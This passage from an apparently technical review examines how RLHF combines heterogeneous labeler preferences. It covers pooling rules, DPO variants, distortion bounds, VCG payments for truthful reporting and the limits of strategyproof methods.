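Park and colleagues then use the pooled probabilities in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their version, POP-DPO, pools the opinions on each question, draws one of two responses from the pooled distribution and treats it as the winner. It then runs ordinary DPO on the resulting comparisons.

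At α = 1, the pooled distribution is the average of the labelers' opinions. This average is the chance that a randomly chosen labeler, picking according to their own probabilities, picks each response, so in expectation POP-DPO is trained on the same labels as ordinary pooled training. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO on such labels follows the Borda count, as a pooled reward model does. Developers who want a different rule must choose another α, and they need several people's opinions on the same question, which ordinary comparison data often lack. Park and colleagues did not test POP-DPO.

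Theorem 4.3 states that pooling opinions and combining rewards give the same result for every α. It assumes a common lower bound on the labelers' rewards and the Plackett-Luce model, under which a labeler's probability for a response is $e^{r_i}$ divided by the sum of $e^{r_i}$ over all responses. The proof treats this sum as equal for all labelers, which a common lower bound does not ensure.

An example with two labelers and two responses shows the difference. Let the first labeler's rewards be (0, 0) and the second's (0, 1), so that both have a minimum of 0, and set α = 1. Combining the rewards and then converting them to probabilities gives the second response a probability of 0.650. Converting first gives opinions of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.269, 0.731), which average to 0.616 for the second response. The theorem does hold at α = 0, where the constants cancel, and at other values when the constants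 are equal.

Probabilities avoid an arbitrary zero because each labeler's must sum to one. But giving every labeler the same total to distribute is itself an interpersonal comparison, and the opinions shift when the set of candidates changes. With α = −1, pooling the opinions of the three labelers who disagreed about A and B gives A 50.4%, nearly a tie.

### The second experiment

Park and colleagues tried Algorithm 4 on summaries of Reddit posts, again without pessimism. They used three reward functions, for a summary's accuracy, coverage and coherence, instead of combining the rewards of different people, and trained on 8,585 rated summaries. They ran the rule at α = −∞, −1, 0, 1 and ∞ and printed the resulting summaries of the first five posts in the test set, but reported no scores.

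The samples don't show α changing the output as intended. With α = −∞ the policy should avoid doing badly on any of the three qualities, including accuracy. In one post, a mother wakes the writer with a loud television, and the writer takes revenge by playing "Gangnam Style". The summary at α = −∞ wrongly has the writer making a racket while asleep. One summary proves little, but the experiment offers no other evidence that α has the intended effect. Qualities of a summary are also a poor substitute for people, because they have no interests to weigh against each other. And because the data were numerical ratings, the three rewards presumably had a more natural common zero than rewards inferred from comparisons.

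### Rival objectives

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024. As Mukherjee and colleagues set it out, it maximizes the average reward of the worst-off group $u$,

$$\min_u\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_u(x,y)]$$

minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. This resembles α = −∞, but MaxMin-RLHF takes the minimum after averaging over the policy's responses. Suppose response X gives two groups rewards of (1, 0), Y gives (0, 1) and Z gives (0.4, 0.4). Park and colleagues' rule always picks Z. Without the penalty, MaxMin-RLHF alternates between X and Y, because each group then averages 0.5. Taking turns seems fair when the same people use the model repeatedly, and less so for someone who asks one important question. MaxMin-RLHF needs a common zero too, since adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group is worst off. Small minorities remain a problem as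 well: on film reviews, Mukherjee and colleagues found rough parity with the majority only once the minority supplied about 20% of the data.

*Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong et al., 2024) starts from a different axiom, which according to Park and colleagues is that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the choice unchanged. The resulting rules combine powers of the rewards, or multiply the rewards together when α = 0. Powers and products make little sense for negative rewards, so these rules need a meaningful zero as well.

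Zhong and colleagues also consider Nash bargaining, which subtracts each person's minimum reward before multiplying. Shifting one person's rewards or changing their unit then doesn't affect the result, so the method needs no interpersonal comparison. If a policy may randomize between A and B and the product uses expected rewards, Nash bargaining selects A two thirds of the time and B one third, matching the sizes of the two camps. Its weakness, as in the example with C above, is that each person's minimum depends on which responses are available.

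Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't use rewards. Halpern and colleagues describe it as a game between two policies, in which a policy wins when a random labeler prefers its response to the other's. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest worst-case chance of winning. With a fixed set of responses and no drift penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average. The lottery always selects a response that a majority prefers to each alternative, if one exists, and randomizes among several responses if the majorities form a cycle.

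The outcome of Nash learning doesn't depend on where each labeler's reward scale has its zero. Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change the outcome either, although adding a near copy still can. However, Nash learning largely ignores how strongly labelers feel, so a bare majority with mild preferences can decide every response, even if the minority cares far more.

### How much welfare the comparisons can hide

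Distortion measures how much average utility is lost by not knowing how strongly people feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define it in *Distortion of AI Alignment* as the worst-case ratio, over populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that some population gets only half the average utility it could have had. They scale utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and assume each labeler follows their own Bradley-Terry model, choosing $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(y)-u(y')))$. A larger $\eta$ means more consistent choices.

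| Method | Policy free to change | Policy kept near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | at least about $\eta$, at most of order $\eta^2$ | can grow exponentially in $\eta$, or without limit |
| Nash learning | about $\eta/2$ | about $\eta/2$ |
| Any method, one comparison per labeler | at least about $\eta/2$ | at least about $\eta/2$ |

The unlimited case for RLHF arises when developers choose the two responses in a pair together instead of drawing them independently. Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee for large $\eta$, but that guarantee is modest. At $\eta = 5$, where a labeler with the strongest possible preference follows it 99.3% of the time, the exact lower bound is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average utility. The bound approaches 1 as choices become noisier, because noisy choices respond almost linearly to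 utility gaps and developers with unlimited data can infer the average gap from win rates. These are worst cases, and Nash learning won't necessarily do better than RLHF for a typical population.

Learning a separate reward for each labeler can avoid the bound. With enough comparisons from each labeler, the Bradley-Terry fit recovers everyone's utilities up to a constant, and these constants don't change how responses rank on average. Park and colleagues' rule at α = 0 could then find the response with the highest average utility, which anonymous comparisons cannot guarantee. This is a strong argument for their proposal, but learning individual rewards this way requires far more data per person than most datasets contain.

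Some of the missing information may be easier to collect. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that utilities are linear in known features, that everyone's weight vectors have the same length, and that researchers can ask about any direction in feature space. One comparison per person then identifies the average weights, and so the response with the highest average utility. This is consistent with Gölz and colleagues, because the equal-length assumption rules out some people caring more than others.

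We cannot learn how far people's tastes differ from one comparison per person. If every person has a counterpart with exactly opposite tastes, every question splits the population 50–50, whether people disagree about one feature or all of them. Ge and colleagues prove that asking each person two questions identifies the whole distribution of weights, because it shows which answers go together. A single question is also enough if it records whether the preference is strong.

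Asking for the best of three responses has a similar effect. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies utilities that follow a joint normal distribution across the population. If all responses have the same average utility, people split evenly between any two of them, whatever the correlations. But if two of three responses are near copies, people choose the other one about half the time, rather than the one-third expected if the utilities were independent and equally variable. Pairwise choices therefore cannot identify the correlations, which best-of-three choices do in general.

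Richer questions help only if the method uses the extra information. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to standard RLHF and Nash learning when each labeler answers several questions, because both methods reduce the answers to win rates. Richer questions also don't reveal the zero point of anyone's utility scale. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to all of a person's utilities doesn't change what that person chooses, however many responses are offered. Developers who want to protect the worst-off must therefore decide for themselves what counts as equally well off.

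## Charging labelers so that they report truthfully

Park and colleagues show how a labeler can gain by exaggerating under the minimum rule (α = −∞), which gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest one any labeler reported for it. Suppose one labeler's true opinion of two responses is (0.6, 0.4) and everyone else's is (0.2, 0.8). If everyone reports honestly, the minimums are 0.2 and 0.4, so the pooled opinion is (1/3, 2/3). If the first labeler instead reports (13/15, 2/15), the minimums become 0.2 and 2/15, and the pooled opinion becomes (0.6, 0.4), which matches that labeler's true opinion. The number of other labelers makes no difference, because the rule uses only the lowest probability reported for each response.

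Averaging the opinions (α = 1) limits the damage, since one labeler among $N$ can move the average by at most $1/N$, but a labeler can still gain by exaggerating. To discourage this, Park and colleagues charge labelers for their influence, adapting the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which economists developed in the 1960s and 1970s for auctions and public goods. The aim is to make the procedure strategyproof, meaning that no labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

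### Why the charge makes honesty optimal

Let $p_i$ be labeler $i$'s true opinion, $P_i$ the opinion they report, and $d$ a measure of distance between opinions. The mechanism chooses the pooled opinion with the smallest total distance from the reports,

$$\hat p = \arg\min_{p} \sum_{i} d(P_i, p),$$

and charges labeler $i$

$$c_i = \sum_{j\neq i} d(P_j, \hat p) - \min_{p}\sum_{j \neq i} d(P_j, p).$$

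The first sum is the other labelers' total distance from the pooled opinion. The second is what that total would have been without labeler $i$, so the charge is the extra distance that $i$'s report causes the others. Labeler $i$'s total loss is $d(p_i, \hat p) + c_i$.

Theorem 5.1 states that honesty minimizes this loss. Labeler $i$ can't affect the second sum in the charge, so only $d(p_i, \hat p) + \sum_{j\neq i} d(P_j, \hat p)$ matters to them. This is the total distance of the pooled opinion from $i$'s true opinion and everyone else's reports. If $i$ reports honestly, the mechanism minimizes this quantity, so no other report can leave $i$ better off. This holds even if the other labelers are dishonest.

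In this example, one labeler is at (0.6, 0.4), two are at (0.2, 0.8), and the pooled distribution is their average. The distance that matches averaging is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_a P_i(a) \ln \frac{P_i(a)}{p(a)}$, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The table gives the first labeler's losses for four possible reports.

| Report | Pooled probability of first response | Distance from true opinion | Charge | Total loss |
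|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8) | 20.0% | 0.382 | 0 | 0.382 |
| (0.6, 0.4), honest | 33.3% | 0.148 | 0.087 | 0.236 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 36.7% | 0.112 | 0.131 | 0.243 |
| (1, 0) | 46.7% | 0.036 | 0.310 | 0.346 |

Without charges, the labeler would do best to report (1, 0), but with them, even a slight exaggeration raises the charge by more than the labeler gains from it. A labeler who copies the others avoids the charge and gets the same result as staying out, so an honest labeler who cares about the outcome never loses by taking part.

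The honest dissenter still pays 0.087, while each member of the majority pays 0.019. Charging people more for stating unusual views is awkward in a method meant to account for disagreement.

### Matching the distance to α

Theorem 5.2 extends the mechanism to other pooling rules by changing the distance. For finite α other than 0 and 1, Park and colleagues use a variant of the Rényi divergence, which up to a constant is

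$$d_\alpha(P_i, p) = \frac{\text{sgn}(\alpha)}{1-\alpha}\Big(1 - \sum_a P_i(a)^\alpha\, p(a)^{1-\alpha}\Big).$$

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. At the minimum of the total distance, $\sum_i (P_i(a)/p(a))^\alpha$ has the same value for every response $a$. Solving for $p(a)$ gives a probability proportional to $(\sum_i P_i(a)^\alpha)^{1/\alpha}$, which is the pooling rule. The total distance is convex in $p$, so gradient descent can find the pooled opinion and the charges, whereas the VCG mechanism in general can require an intractable search over outcomes.

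The theorem as printed has a small error at α = 0, where it pairs the geometric mean with the KL divergence from the reports to the pooled opinion. Minimizing that divergence gives the ordinary average. The result holds if the divergence is taken from the pooled opinion to the reports instead. The formula also gives no distance for the minimum rule itself, only for rules close to it with very negative α.

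A developer might prefer a negative α because it is fairer to people who strongly dislike a response, but the charges guarantee honesty only if labelers measure their own dissatisfaction by $d_\alpha$.

### What the mechanism assumes about labelers

Park and colleagues assume that someone with the opinion (0.6, 0.4) wants the pooled opinion to be (0.6, 0.4). But a person who slightly prefers the first response may want to see it every time, not 60% of the time. Labelers may also care more about the trained model's behaviour than about the pooled opinion on one question. Training on one question also affects the model's answers to others, so a labeler might accept a high charge on that question to change many other answers.

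The mechanism also assumes a fixed value for how much labelers care about the result relative to money. Suppose the labeler at (0.6, 0.4) values a unit of distance at half a unit of money. Their best report is then (0.44, 0.56), which reverses their stated preference. If they value it at two units, their best report is (0.8, 0.2). A labeler who cares only about money does best by reporting the average of the others' opinions, if they can guess it, because they then pay nothing. Crowdworkers who will never use the model are probably close to this case, so charges could lead them to hide the disagreement that developers want to measure. A general VCG mechanism avoids this problem by asking participants how much money each outcome is worth to them, but that question is much harder to answer.

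The charges also don't prevent collusion. If the two labelers at (0.2, 0.8) both report (0.1, 0.9), each one's total loss falls from 0.063 to 0.046, while the honest dissenter's rises from 0.236 to 0.417. Either colluder would do even better by breaking the agreement, so they need to trust each other, unless one person controls both accounts.

Park and colleagues did not test the mechanism in an experiment. They acknowledge that most RLHF systems impose no such costs. But they argue that a government agency regulating a single shared model could impose them through taxes, and that companies could adjust labelers' pay. For example, a company could pay a flat fee minus the charge. The proof still works if the fee doesn't depend on the labeler's report.

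Payments seem more natural when the participants are organizations with money at stake. Hao and Duan (2026) describe two examples in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*. Haoran Sun and colleagues designed payment rules for fine-tuning one model on several reward models, and Soumalias and colleagues used auction-style payments to combine advertisers' preferences over a model's output. Hao and Duan consider per-query payments too costly to settle with ordinary mobile users.

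Personalized reward models mostly remove the incentive to misreport. A labeler who misreports gets a model fitted to tastes they don't have, and affects other people only slightly, through the shared representation. Clustering labelers restores some of the incentive, because everyone in a cluster shares a reward model.

### The limits of doing without payments

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) looks for strategyproof methods that need no payments. It assumes that labelers care about the reward they get from the final policy, which is more realistic than assuming they care about a pooled opinion.

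They first show that a labeler can easily gain by misreporting. Response *a* has features (1/2, 1/2) and response *b* has features (3/4, 0). Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and labeler 2 only about the second, with weights (0, 1). A method that maximizes average reward picks *a*, whose total reward is 1 against 0.75 for *b*, and labeler 1 gets 0.5. Now suppose labeler 1 reports weights of (1, −1), pretending to dislike what labeler 2 values. The reported total for *a* drops to 0.5, so the method picks *b*. Labeler 1's true reward rises to 0.75, and labeler 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

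The same lie can also change the choice made by MaxMin-RLHF, which picks the option that is best for the worst-off person. If labeler 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2), honest reports lead to *a*, which gives both people 0.5. When labeler 1 lies, *a* appears to give labeler 1 nothing, so the method picks *b* instead.

A single liar can also destroy nearly all the available welfare. In another example, every labeler but one mildly prefers *a*. The remaining labeler gains almost nothing from *b* but claims to care intensely about a feature of *b* that nobody values. An averaging method then picks *b*.

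Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $N$ labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/N$ of the best achievable welfare, even with unlimited data. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. By this theorem, if a deterministic voting rule can elect at least three different options and no voter can ever gain by misreporting, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

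The theorem applies because an election can be turned into an RLHF problem. Each option becomes a response with its own feature, so labelers can hold any ranking. A labeler gets a reward of 1 from their favourite response, almost 1 from their second choice, and almost 0 from everything else. A strategyproof training method would also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either follow one labeler or only ever choose between two responses.

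Suppose the method follows labeler 1, whose favourite is everyone else's last choice, while the others' favourite is labeler 1's second choice. The method then achieves a total reward of about 1 when about $N$ was available. A method limited to two responses can do even worse, because everyone may prefer other responses.

Randomizing doesn't help, because Gibbard also proved that a strategyproof random rule must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules limited to two options. If all labelers have different favourites but share a second choice, picking a random labeler's favourite again yields about 1 out of $N$.

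With ten labelers, the guarantee is therefore at most 10%. This is the worst case over all possible preferences, and a typical population may lose much less.

### Taking the median instead

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by restricting which policies are possible. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates each labeler's weights on $k$ known features from that labeler's own comparisons. It takes the median weight on each feature and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians compatible with the data. A labeler whose weight is already above the median can't raise the median by claiming a larger weight.

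The method assumes that the policy can set the average level of each feature independently. The best policy then pushes each feature to the top or bottom of its range, depending only on the sign of the median weight, so a separate majority vote in effect decides each feature. The assumption often fails for real responses because their features conflict. For example, a response can't be both very short and very thorough. It also fails in the two-labeler example above, where only *a* and *b* are available.

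If the assumption holds, labeler $i$ can gain at most $\kappa_i\sqrt{k/n}$ by misreporting, ignoring constants and logarithms, where $n$ is the number of comparisons from each labeler. The factor $\kappa_i$ measures how well labeler $i$'s comparisons cover every possible policy, including bad ones that a lie might bring about. Some gain remains possible because estimation error can give a weight the wrong sign.

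The bound on lost welfare, with a similar coverage factor omitted, has the form

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{N}} + N\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

The second term grows with the number of labelers. With 100 labelers and 10 features, each labeler would have to make 100,000 comparisons to bring that term down to 1, while PRISM has about 19 per person. The bound is probably loose, since it keeps the factor $N$ even when all labelers have identical preferences.

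The first term has a more serious problem because it relies on a lemma that the median weight approaches the average as the number of labelers grows, which is false for skewed preferences. Suppose 60% of labelers put a weight of +1 on a feature and 40% put −4 on it. The median is +1 however many labelers there are, but the average is −1. If the feature ranges from −1 to 1, the method sets it to 1 and achieves an average reward of −1, whereas setting it to −1 would achieve +1. The claim that the method converges to the best policy therefore holds only if the median and average weights agree in sign. Otherwise, a majority with weak preferences can override a minority with strong ones, as can happen with a pooled reward model.

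### Directions and intensities

VCG charges make it costly to claim strong feelings. Developers can also remove the incentive to exaggerate without payments, by counting only which response each labeler prefers and not how strongly. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that this works when utilities are linear in known features and the model faces choices between two responses. Developers can settle each choice with any voting rule in which extra support never hurts a response. Each labeler's expected utility is a sum over the choices, so their best strategy is to vote honestly on every one.

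Ordinary pooled RLHF approaches such a rule if labelers always choose the response they prefer. The trained model then has the same average effect on everyone as picking a random labeler for each question and giving that labeler's choice. With 100 equally weighted labelers, each has a 1% chance of being picked, and lying only means that a labeler who is picked gets a response they like less.

The result assumes that training and deployment have the same mix of questions, and that the model picks each response with the probability implied by its fitted reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues study policies that maximize reward, so their examples of manipulation don't contradict this result. Developers who train a model to give the top-scoring response nearly every time can't rely on the guarantee.

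When choices are noisy, labelers again have an incentive to exaggerate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeler who acts as if the reward gap between two responses were larger picks the preferred one more often and gains influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that overstating intensity always benefits the labeler in this setting, and that the benefit grows with the overstatement. It seems odd to call this dishonest, since the labeler is only choosing the response they like better more consistently, as the instructions presumably asked. The remaining incentive also shrinks exponentially as labelers become more decisive.

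Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following a random labeler, like using the median, can lose almost all of the achievable welfare because it ignores intensity. This happens when a small group cares intensely and a large majority weakly wants the opposite. They didn't find this pattern in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, and the losses there were limited. But some of the 2,387 people who judged language model responses would have been better off if the model had chosen at random.

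### Checking reports against the facts

When a question has a correct answer, developers can give more influence to labelers who report more accurately. Hao and Duan consider a navigation app whose users report how likely it is that a road is congested. The platform later checks each report against road sensors and multiplies the user's weight by 1 minus a small constant times their squared error. A user who believes the probability is 0.6 keeps the most weight on average by reporting 0.6, because their expected squared error is then 0.24, compared with 0.28 if they report 0.8 and 0.40 if they report 1.

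Whether honesty maximizes a user's expected weight depends on the scoring rule. In an example from Hao and Duan, a platform assigns a weight of 1 for an error of at most 0.2, 0.5 for an error of up to 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The same user would then expect a weight of 0.3 for reporting honestly and 0.6 for reporting 0.8.

Under their own rule, the platform's average loss approaches that of the most accurate user over time. The method can't settle disagreements about tone or politics, because there is no later measurement to compare the reports with. Treating the majority's opinion as the correct answer would also be a mistake, since labelers could then gain weight by agreeing with the majority.

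The evidence of misreporting that Hao and Duan cite comes from settings other than RLHF. Weather forecasters have exaggerated the chance of rain, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, have lied in screening questions about their demographics, experience or devices to get better-paid tasks. Those workers had no apparent interest in steering a model. Park, Kleine Buening, Wojtowicz and their colleagues derive the incentive to misreport preferences from theory, without data on labelers who did so. A paid labeler among thousands has little to gain from misreporting. Organized groups with a political or commercial interest in a model's answers seem more likely to misreport, and they are also best placed to collude.
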